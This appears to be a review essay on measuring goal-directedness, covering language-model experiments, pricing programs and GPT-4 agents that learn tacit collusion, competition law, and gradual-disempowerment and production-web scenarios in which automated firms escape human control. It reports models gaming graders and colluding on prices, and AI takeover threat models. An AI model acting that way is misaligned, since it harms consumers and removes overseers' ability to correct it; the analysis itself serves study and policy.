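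In one example, a mouse walks on ice and slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse heads right. If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left and give the mouse time to learn, a mouse that wants the cheese should start heading left. If they instead make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, it should aim away from the cheese. A mouse that heads right only out of habit would keep heading right in both cases. This test answers the triviality objection well, because a goal invented to fit the old behaviour gives no reason to expect the new behaviour.

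By this definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained policies in the same way, since those policies adapt only through retraining. Language models fit this division less neatly, because a sentence in their instructions can change how they act without retraining.

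MacDermott and colleagues object that the method depends on which variables the observer labels as "mechanisms" (the rules that govern the others). The same causal model can contain an agent under one labeling but not another. They also prefer a measure of degree to a yes-or-no answer. But they concede that their own score covers only the situations in which someone measured it, and suggest combining the two approaches by measuring the score again after an intervention. This combination is probably the best available for a practical question about a firm.

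Interventions are hard to replace with more observation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove that even a competent agent's past behaviour may not determine what it will do in a new setting. They describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects exactly. Doctors then want to use it on patients taking a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different beliefs about how the body works fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, the first treatment would succeed for 20 percent of these patients and the second for 80 percent; under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 percent. The AI has the same goal either way, but its choice depends on which belief it holds, and an observer can't tell that from its past behaviour. Bellot and colleagues also show when an observer can rule out some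 choices, which is easier if the new conditions were already common in the old setting.

### Simple goals and sparse rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how often a policy would turn up among policies generated to pursue randomly chosen goals with how often it would turn up among policies generated at random. To keep out contrived goals, they favour *sparse* ones, which give a reward in only a few situations. Any behaviour can be explained by a goal that rewards each move separately, but few policies are good at reaching one distant square.

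Calculating this ratio directly is impractical, so they train a classifier to guess which of the two ways produced a given policy. If the classifier gives goal-chasing a probability of 80 percent, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 10,000 small artificial environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy's actions left it where it was. Goal-chasing policies stayed put less often and kept more places within reach.

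Xu and Rivera also adapted the idea to an open language model, Llama-2-7B. They trained versions of it on maths problems, with the training signal coming from either every *token* (a word or piece of a word) or one random token per text. A classifier could tell the versions apart by their internal activity, even on a different set of problems. But this may have little to do with goals, because the classifier detected how dense the training signal was, and the link from a sparse signal to a goal is an assumption.

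### How far language models use their abilities

A poor result may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of interest. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved had it made full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

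For instance, suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, a model's measured abilities would allow an 18 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower. Its score is 2/3. A less capable model can still score 1 if it builds as high as its abilities allow.

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. They could measure each block as often as they liked, but the readings were noisy. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately a model estimated a single block's height, then simulated how well it would choose blocks if it measured them as carefully in the larger task. Every model tested took significantly fewer measurements when the estimate was only one step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro even wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then continued with only one.

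Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Their ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" made it somewhat more goal-directed, but not fully. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal that its training favoured, such as finishing quickly.

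Later work, such as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also looks inside the models. The researchers tested the open model GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were toward the key. A measure based only on the stated goal would count these moves as noise, although they follow a pattern.

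Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers, called *probes*, to read the model's internal activity. They recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted this map. The map helps determine whether a model that walks the wrong way has another goal or is wrong about where the goal is, which behaviour alone can't settle.

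A system's errors over many attempts can also help show whether it consistently pursues a goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had models attempt the same tasks many times and split their error into *bias*, the part that stays the same across attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has only bias, as one would expect if it consistently pursued the wrong goal. Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent or more so.

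This suggests that many failures on long tasks don't come from a stable goal. It is weaker evidence about reward-seeking, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They worry that bias would dominate where the two differ. The late o3 snapshot's broken promises closely followed its beliefs about the grader, so they look more like failures from bias.

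### Is there an objective answer?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their objections is that an observer can describe a goal at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or anything that would stop its hunger. A bakery may want profit this month, profit over ten years, or profit without dismissing anyone. Experiments can distinguish between some of these descriptions, but there will always be finer ones.

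This limit is real but often harmless, because an observer only needs to distinguish between descriptions that predict different answers to the question at hand. For example, a council that wants to know whether a bakery would accept lower profits to drive out a rival needs to determine whether the bakery is pursuing profit or market share. It doesn't need to know what the owner plans to buy with the money.

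Another problem is that a system's behavior can't reveal a goal if nothing it does affects whether the goal is achieved. If there is no cheese in the maze, no path is better than any other, so a mouse that craves cheese looks the same as one that doesn't. A stone that craved cheese couldn't show it, because it can't move. If a black hole will swallow the mouse wherever it goes, its moves can't show whether it wants to be swallowed. MacDermott and colleagues would give all of these a score of zero, which is sensible if zero means that there is no evidence of a goal, but it would be a mistake to read it as evidence that there is no goal.

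The objection about interacting agents is the most serious. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the maze, each able to watch the other. If the first moves away from the cheese, the second has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what the first expects the second to do. Game theory can handle such loops, but the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The same problem arises with two bakeries, where an owner who refuses to cut prices may be passing up profit or avoiding a price war that would cost more. The same choices could score low or high for profit-seeking, depending on how the observer models the rival's response.

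Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system, because different systems may pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' weights identified the task no better than chance. This shows that goals can be hard to read from raw weights, but it is only weak evidence against probes like those of Arghal and colleagues, which read a single model's activity while it runs.

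Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well an observer's model fits a system. Abel and colleagues similarly argue that an observer has to choose where the system ends, which causes to include, which goals count as meaningful and which changes count as adapting. But a measurement can depend on an observer's choices without being arbitrary. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, and an observer can get either one wrong. Once an observer has fixed the system, its options, the candidate goals and the rival explanations, other people can check the score. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful on those terms, although they would rather study agents in realistic simulations.

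### Scoring a market

Of these objections, the one about interacting agents matters most for markets, which consist almost entirely of such agents. How finely the goal is defined also matters, since "profit" could mean each firm's profit or the whole industry's. Markets are also harder to measure because no single variable is the market's decision. The maximum entropy measure can treat many decisions as one joint decision, but the result then needs careful interpretation.

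Suppose two bakeries each choose a high or a low price every day, with these daily profits in euros.

| Prices | First bakery | Second bakery | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| First low, second high | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| First high, second low | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| Both low | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Each bakery earns more that day with a low price, whatever the other does, so both choose low every day. Each scores 0.69 for its own profit, for a total of 1.39. The pair, treated as one system, also scores 1.39 for the goal of cheap bread. It scores 1.39 for combined profit too, because it reliably produces the lowest possible combined profit (the signed version gives −1.39). Someone who calculated only one of these scores could conclude that the market aims at cheap bread, or that it aims at profit.

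We can separate the explanations with an intervention of the kind Kenton and colleagues propose. Suppose the council pays each bakery 50 euros a day to keep its price high. Each bakery now earns more by charging a high price, whatever the other does, so if the owners want profit for themselves, both will switch to high prices. If the market aimed at cheap bread, prices would stay low. If both bakeries switch, a market goal explains nothing that the owners' goals don't, so on Dennett's criterion there is no reason to attribute one.

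If both bakeries instead kept their prices high without any payment, although each could earn more that day by undercutting the other, combined profit would predict their choices better than each bakery's profit that day. The owners may have agreed on a price, or each may expect the other to retaliate tomorrow. If they expect retaliation, their own goals still explain the prices, as long as the observer counts more than one day's profit. A goal for the pair would also have to predict the prices better than each bakery's longer-term profit does.

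## A worked case: algorithms that learn to charge high prices

Two bakeries are in *tacit collusion* if each keeps its prices high only because it expects the other to retaliate against a price cut. Economists have found that pricing programs can reach high prices without a deal or an instruction to avoid competition. These programs are a good case for applying each test because researchers can pause a simulated market, change one thing and restart it.

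### Two programs and a table of values

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms that sell similar products, each at a cost of 1 per unit. In every period, each firm's pricing program picks one of 15 prices between about 1.43 and 1.97. If each firm chose its most profitable price given the other's current price, both would end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price in this market. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price. The programs aren't given these figures or the number of customers they would lose by charging more. Their only inputs are both firms' last prices and their own firm's profit.

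Each program uses *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 pairs of prices that the firms could have charged last time, and a column for each of the 15 prices it could charge now. Each cell estimates the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every period, the program updates the one cell it has just used:

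new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next row)

Here α is the weight on new experience, δ is the discount factor, and the "next row" is the one for the prices the firms have just charged. In the main experiment α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the program earns 0.30, and the best cell in the next row holds 5.20. The new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04. Because the rule includes the next row, the value learned for a price reflects how the rival reacts to it.

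At first the programs choose prices at random, then they increasingly choose the price with the highest value in the table. They still choose at random 67 percent of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2 percent of the time after a million. A session ends when neither program's preferred prices have changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measure the result by the *profit gain*:

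Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was 85 percent in the main experiment and between 70 and 90 percent across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. Monopoly profit in this market is about 51 percent above competitive profit, so a gain of 85 percent means each firm earned about 44 percent more than under competition. The gain fell to 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four.

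### A forced price cut

To find out whether the high prices would return after a disturbance, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, to whatever would earn it the most in that period, and then let it follow its own table again. The other program cut its price in response, which economists call *punishment*, although it requires no anger or plan. In most cases, both programs were back at their old prices after five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program forced to cut its price ended up worse off, typically by 3 or 4 percent.

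In 92 percent of sessions, the programs also returned to their usual prices from all 225 pairs of starting prices, so the outcome shows plasticity as well as persistence. After a small forced cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. This would be strange for a system that merely slides back to its resting point, like a marble in a bowl, but it makes sense if cuts lead to punishment.

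A simple rule can produce this kind of recovery. According to *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful Q-learning programs in a simplified market learned "win-stay, lose-shift", or keeping a price that worked well and changing one that didn't. The two bakeries from the earlier price table could follow this rule by keeping a price that earned at least 100 euros and switching otherwise.

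| Day | First bakery | Second bakery | First bakery's profit | Second bakery's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Low (forced) | High | 120 | 30 |
| Tuesday | Low | Low | 60 | 60 |
| Wednesday | High | High | 100 | 100 |

The first bakery gains 20 euros on Monday and loses 40 on Tuesday, compared with charging the high price throughout. Prices are high again by Wednesday, although neither bakery has thought about the other's motives.

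The high prices therefore pass the test for disturbances to prices, but they hold up less well when the set of competitors changes. When Calvano and colleagues let one firm enter and leave the market at random, the profit gain fell below 60 percent and many of the price cuts became profitable.

### Strategy or poor learning

High prices could arise because the programs punish price cuts or because they never learned that undercutting is profitable. To distinguish these explanations, Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions that make punishment possible. A program with no memory of past prices can't respond to a cut, and a program that gives little weight to future profits won't be deterred by a response. Without memory, the profit gain was only slightly larger than what limiting the programs to 15 prices could produce by itself. With memory but a discount factor of only 0.35, the profit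 gain was 16 percent.

Several critics nevertheless think the high prices are a mistake. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, found that such prices can result from too little exploration, and that programs compete more when they explore more thoroughly. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes the high prices and the apparent punishment to programs that experiment at the same time and are slow to change what they have learned. It reports that seeming collusion can emerge quickly even among short-sighted programs without memory.

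Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, object to the forced price cut test itself, because non-collusive strategies can produce the same dip and recovery. For example, a bakery might always charge the average of its usual price and its rival's last price. If the usual price is 100 cents and the rival charges 80 for a day, the bakery will charge 90 the next day and later drift back to 100. The rival may still have gained from the cut, in which case the bakery's response doesn't deter it from cutting its price again.

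This is a good objection to relying on the price pattern alone, but Calvano and colleagues also found that the price cuts were almost never profitable. Their claim that the programs "systematically" learn to collude is harder to defend. Each program's strategy was the best reply to the other's in only about half the sessions, although the average loss from not playing the best reply was 0.2 percent. In a simpler market with two possible prices, den Boer and colleagues found that many of the high prices did not come from collusive strategies.

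The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues accept that programs sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, which they call "spurious" collusion. Whether a program learns genuine collusion depends partly on how much it explores and how.

Another objection was that Q-learning is too slow to matter. At one period an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) replaced the tables with neural networks, which can apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. These programs needed about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years. But their profit gain was much smaller, about 30 percent on average, and only 36 percent of the forced price cuts were unprofitable.

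Even that 36 percent needs careful interpretation, because an unprofitable cut is evidence of punishment only if prices are high to begin with. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level, 41 percent of cuts were unprofitable because there is little to gain by undercutting a low price. In the sessions that passed the test, Frick found a one-period punishment followed by a gradual return to high prices. When cuts were profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent, but this figure spreads the effect of one cut over 100 periods. On the same scale, an unpunished gain of 20 percent in one period would appear as 0.2 percent.

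Frick also maps one pair of programs in detail and finds two stable price levels. After a small cut, prices return to the higher level, but after a large cut they settle near the competitive level and stay there. For a pair like this, a single large cut might end the high prices permanently.

The evidence supports punishment as the cause of high prices in some simulations and poor learning in others. A competition authority therefore can't infer the cause from the prices alone and needs to test the particular programs involved.

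### Whose goal it is, and how strong

Where programs punish price cuts, a high price is a means to profit. It is profitable only because a cut would reduce later profits, so prices fall when the programs are made to give less weight to future profits. High prices that come from poor learning may survive that change, and are then closer to a side effect of how the programs experiment.

Calvano and colleagues also paired programs that had finished learning with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, so each program had learned to keep prices high with one particular rival rather than learning a general rule for doing so. The new pairs adapted in less than a tenth of the original time, though to a somewhat lower profit gain.

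The experiments with unequal costs count against attributing the goal to the pair. To earn the largest combined profit, the firm with lower costs should sell more and its rival less. The programs settled on prices that gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gain and made the total smaller. That is easier to explain if each program seeks its own profit. The pair is also not a group agent, because no part of it stores a target for combined profit. Each learning program has its own profit as its goal. Once learning stops, only a table of reactions remains, which is closer to a mechanical rule.

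How strongly the programs tend toward high combined profit varies a great deal. Frick estimates that firms choosing prices at random would have a profit gain of about 40 percent, since most of the allowed prices are above the competitive one. The language models that built towers were scored by their share of the possible improvement over random behaviour. On the same measure, Calvano and colleagues' programs score (85 − 40) ÷ (100 − 40), or 0.75, while Frick's score −0.17. Frick's programs do charge more than the competitive price, but together they earn less than firms pricing at random would.

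### Language models that avoid price wars

Language models can set prices without years of practice in a market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. They told each copy to maximise its user's long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The copies could communicate only through their prices, but each wrote notes and plans for its own later use.

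Prices rose above the competitive level under both instructions. The first was only a reminder that profit was what mattered, and it led to profits close to those of a monopoly. The second was a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and it led to lower prices. When one copy had the first instruction and its rival had the second, both still charged high prices, but the copy with the second earned more. An owner who discovered this would have a reason to switch to the second instruction, which might bring prices down over time.

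To look for the mechanism, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced the model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then raised its price by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. The researchers also erased the model's other notes each time, but that can't explain why the two sentences had opposite effects, so the plans clearly influenced prices. But only 239 of the models' 88,419 sentences mentioned price wars, so it is hard to say how much of the high price came from plans to avoid them.

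The evidence that prices would return after a disturbance is weaker here, because it comes from ordinary price movements rather than forced cuts. Under the first instruction, when one copy cut its price by 10 cents, the other tended to cut its own by about 1 cent in the next period. Under the second, the response was about a fifth as large. This may be mild punishment, or the model may only be following its rival's price.

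Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the first instruction. The average profit gain was about 43 percent, so a much more capable model still priced above the competitive level. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports similar results in simulated financial markets, where reinforcement-learning trading programs sustained collusive profits "without agreement, communication, or intent".

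*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies of language models use nearly identical agents in highly simplified markets, and examines whether collusion survives when the agents differ. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which agents learned to charge more when they kept the same trading partner. This fits the collapse in profits when Calvano and colleagues swapped partners. It also suggests that operators of online marketplaces, who can decide which agents meet, might keep prices down by changing the pairings.

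### Petrol stations in Germany

Calvano and colleagues note that more than a third of the vendors in a 2015 sample of best-selling Amazon items had already automated their prices, but firms rarely disclose how their software works. In the best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues examined German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had to infer when each station adopted the software from sudden changes in how it set prices. Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, so the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

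In the 2020 working paper, Assad and the same co-authors reported these changes in margins (the gap between a station's price and its costs):

| Market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| All markets with competitors | 9% higher |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 28% higher |

If the software had only improved demand forecasts, stations without competitors should have gained too. But margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in two-station markets only when both stations had the software. This is good evidence that the software reduced competition, but it doesn't show how. Margins took a couple of years to rise, which would fit gradual learning by the software, but Frick notes that human managers have taken about as long to learn to coordinate petrol prices. Nobody forced one station to cut its price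 and watched how the other responded, so we don't know what keeps margins high or whether high margins would return after a disturbance.

Pricing software can also help customers. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, describes evidence that it makes rents respond faster to market conditions, which can lower rents in a downturn. Banning all such software would remove this benefit.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

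Competition law in most countries does not forbid high prices as such. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. European Union law covers agreements and "concerted practices". A shop owner who sees a rival's price and decides against a price war has broken neither rule. To prohibit that decision, a court would have to tell the owner to ignore an obvious fact or what price to charge.

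Authorities have also tolerated tacit collusion because they thought people would rarely manage it. Calvano and colleagues argue that software may make it more common, in which case a lenient policy would miss more cases. But software also provides new evidence. A court can't rerun a manager's decisions, but it could order a firm to hand over its pricing program and then have it tested in a simulation of the market, for instance to see how it responds to a forced price cut.

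Recent action on pricing software has mostly targeted arrangements between people or the sharing of data. In 2024, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement the department proposed in November 2025 bars the software from using competing landlords' current confidential data to recommend rents, and requires any of their confidential data used to train RealPage's models to be at least 12 months old. This removes an input that helps landlords coordinate, regardless of any goal the software may have had.

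Two state laws go further. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data. It bans using such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing others to adopt the software's recommended prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because the complaint no longer has to include facts suggesting that the firms did not act independently. A New York law, in force since December 2025, covers software that pools several landlords' data to recommend rents. Landlords who knowingly or recklessly set rents with such software are treated as having made an unlawful agreement, even if they never spoke to one another.

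These measures make an agreement easier to prove or let the use of shared software substitute for one. They would do little about two firms that run separate programs and watch each other's public prices, as in the simulations. Fish and colleagues describe merchants who ask a language model whether it would collude, get the answer no, and use it in good faith. Their prices may still rise. Daniel Glad, an official at the Justice Department, warned in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance", but a company can know exactly how its software works without having made an agreement.

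### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) address a wider problem in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many laws make liability depend on intent, but current AI agents don't have intentions in the way people do, so a firm might escape liability by leaving a task to software. They propose objective standards, which judge conduct against an external benchmark, such as reasonable care, rather than by state of mind. They hold the people and companies behind the program responsible, rather than the program itself.

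For pricing, such a standard might require a firm to test its program against several simulated rivals before using it. A firm that skipped the test, or saw the program punish price cuts and used it anyway, would be liable for the higher prices without anyone having to decide whether the program had a goal.

One objection is that some AI systems do act in ways that the law could usefully call intentional. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. They draw on experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing goals. These factors could help where a law requires intent. In tacit collusion, though, the missing element is an agreement. A human manager may fully intend to keep prices high and still act legally without one, so showing that a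 program has the same intention would not make its prices unlawful.

An objective standard has a similar difficulty, because a duty of reasonable care has to specify what firms must take care to avoid. If the law allows a manager to match a rival's high price, it is hard to see why a firm is careless when its software does the same. Legislators would first have to decide what to forbid. They could forbid programs that punish price cuts, but this would miss high prices that come from poor learning. They could instead forbid prices above the competitive level, but courts would have to work out what that level is, and many firms would risk penalties for ordinary pricing.

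The harm also depends on which two programs interact. A firm might test its software carefully, find that it competes, and later meet a rival whose software leads it to stop competing. This is a serious problem for a one-time test, but less so for a duty to keep checking. Some of that duty could therefore go to marketplace operators, who can see both sides and change how often the same sellers meet.

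Another approach is to build obedience to the law into the software, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. This would be useful when agents can send messages. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models used messages to collude. But an agent that follows current law perfectly could still learn to charge high prices without communicating, because the law mostly permits that.

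Making the software a legal person would not solve the problem either. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders, who can be found, questioned and replaced under the law. There is usually someone comparable behind a pricing program, since a seller chose it and keeps the profit. Liability would be harder to assign if an agent traded on its own account and no one could be found behind it.

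Liability for high prices therefore requires a rule about conduct, a person or firm that could have followed it, and evidence that the conduct raised prices, but not the label "goal-directed". The tests for goal-directedness are more useful for gathering that evidence and choosing a remedy. If two programs punish price cuts, a fine that leaves both unchanged may do little to lower prices, while retraining them or changing their partners could bring prices down. If the programs merely learned badly, making them explore more might be enough, and the firms may not have known that anything was wrong.

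## Gradual disempowerment: what changes if the process has a goal

The largest claim about unplanned harm from AI has to rest mostly on argument, because researchers can't rerun a whole society the way they rerun a simulated market. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, even if no AI system tries to seize power.

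"Gradual Disempowerment" uses coffee to illustrate today's economy. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it mostly because they want wages, and customers can buy it mostly because they earn wages too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. If AI did most of the work, less money would reach workers by default, and firms would have less reason to make what those workers want. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay comfortable but decide very little. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

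### Six claims and what they require

Parts of the argument require only *drift*, which is movement away from an outcome because whatever maintained that outcome has weakened. A boat drifts when its rope breaks, whether or not anything is pulling it toward the rocks. Other parts require selection, and some of the wording suggests a goal.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Governments, economies and other large systems now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees this | Only a fact about the present |
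| People keep these systems in line on purpose, for example by voting, and also without trying, because the systems need their work | A mechanism that holds the outcome in place |
| If the systems need people less, they may serve people less well | Drift |
| Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively | Selection, or firms and AI systems with goals of their own |
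| Trouble in one system can spread to the others | Drift and links between systems, though people with goals may speed it up |
| People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes | A loss that people can't reverse |

The argument relies heavily on the idea that systems serve people because they need them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of states funded by oil revenue. These governments depend less on their citizens' taxes, so they have less reason to listen to them, even if no one wants the citizens silenced. Something similar may apply to culture. In the past, a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. This selection protected people by limiting how harmful customs could become. If AI systems could keep a custom going without human followers, that protection would weaken, and customs could begin to drift.

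In other parts of the argument, selection works against people. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement to eventually lose out to those who don't. Whether that happens soon depends on the size of the disadvantage, and evidence on concrete plants and young firms suggests that markets can take decades to remove firms that are merely less profitable. States are few and rarely disappear, so the pressure on them would have to come mainly from imitation and the fear of falling behind.

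Kulveit and colleagues use their strongest wording about goals, writing that markets might "increasingly optimize for AI-driven activities" and that states might end up "optimizing for their own persistence and power". The argument about markets doesn't require a goal, since firms will cater to AI systems if those systems do more of the spending. A goal is more plausible for a state, which can be a group agent with targets that outlast its officials. But Kulveit and colleagues also write that people could lose influence simply because individuals and institutions follow local incentives.

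Irreversibility can also make a process look more purposeful than it is. People might be unable to regain their influence because they have lost the means to do it, rather than because something is acting to stop them.

Even when someone has a goal, the loss of human influence may be only a side effect of pursuing it. A firm that replaces its accountants with software wants cheaper accounts. The remaining staff may no longer be able to threaten a strike, but that wasn't necessarily the reason for the change. If a regulator's approval takes six weeks and the firm lobbies to abolish the requirement, however, reducing people's influence is a means to faster sales. The tobacco industry's decades of effort to shape policy and public attitudes, which Kulveit and colleagues mention, fits the second case.

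### A walk to a restaurant

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) illustrates a robust agent-agnostic process with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Leaders and followers may also swap places without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one member to leave it.

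The example makes robustness look easier to explain than it usually is, because everyone in the group wants to eat at the restaurant. In the harmful cases nobody wants the final result, so something other than a shared intention has to keep the process going.

Critch's main harmful case is the *production web*. Competing technology companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers, and soon the software does most of the managing itself. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade with each other faster than human-run banks and regulators can follow, and eventually they can operate without anyone outside the web. For years they supply people with cheap goods, which makes it hard to argue in court that they do any harm. By the time people recognise the danger, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then use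 up or destroy resources that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

In a second version of the story, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on the companies' spending. Some countries adopt looser rules to attract these companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance, and this version, like the others, ends with human extinction.

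Critch attributes this to a *control loop*, a mechanism that keeps a process on course. Competition rewards faster production and eliminates slower production, so an observer who has identified the loop doesn't need to know which jobs will go first to predict that people will lose their roles.

Critch's stories are useful for finding a mechanism, but they aren't evidence that the outcome is robust, because Critch chose how each one ends. The version in which governments respond comes closest to a real test, because it includes a disturbance (new reporting rules) and something that compensates for it (companies moving to places with looser rules). Whether enough real companies would move depends on how much the rules cost them and how many countries impose them.

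Critch advises against calling these processes agents because doing so would cause more confusion than it is worth, although the post offers an informal definition for readers who want one. The advice seems sound, since the production web is more like the moth population than a thermostat. Competition has no target for how much of the economy machines should run.

Not every such process is harmful. Critch endorses a proposal for companies to compete to supply AI regulation, and this system might also keep working regardless of which companies took part.

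### How much ignoring people would pay

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the production web in an exchange with Critch. He argued that competition may explain why companies invest nearly everything they earn, but not who finally gets the proceeds. If each company's AI really served its shareholders, it should hand over the money when they asked, or at least warn them that they were about to run out of food.

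Critch replied that a company's board might tell its automated chief executive to stop checking in with them because the meetings were slowing the company down. Every board would want the others to stop doing this, but none could stop alone without putting its company at a disadvantage. Christiano thinks a system that keeps its board content while moving further from what the board wants is already misaligned, so he sees the story as a familiar failure of individual AI systems. Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, and thinks many small concessions could add up to a disaster.

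The more important disagreement is about size. Christiano gives an example in which people on average save 99 percent of their income and one person saves only 95 percent, spending the rest on other things they value. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, Christiano says, that person's share of it will have fallen by about half. Under simple compounding, where wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, the fall is smaller:

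fraction of the original share kept = 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

The person keeps about 69 percent of their original share. The economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before the share fell by half, so the corrected figure strengthens Christiano's point.

But the conclusion changes if the spending comes out of wealth instead of income. Suppose that each year people on average spend 1 percent of everything they own, this person spends 5 percent, and all of them earn the same return. The person's share then shrinks by about 4 percent a year, however fast the economy grows. An economy that doubles every year needs about 13 years to grow 10,000-fold, which leaves the person with 58 percent of their original share. One that grows by 10 percent a year needs about 97 years, which leaves them with 2 percent. A small yearly cost therefore matters little during a short burst of growth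 but a great deal over a century of competition. (Christiano also notes that taxes typically move far more than this from people who save a lot to people who save less.)

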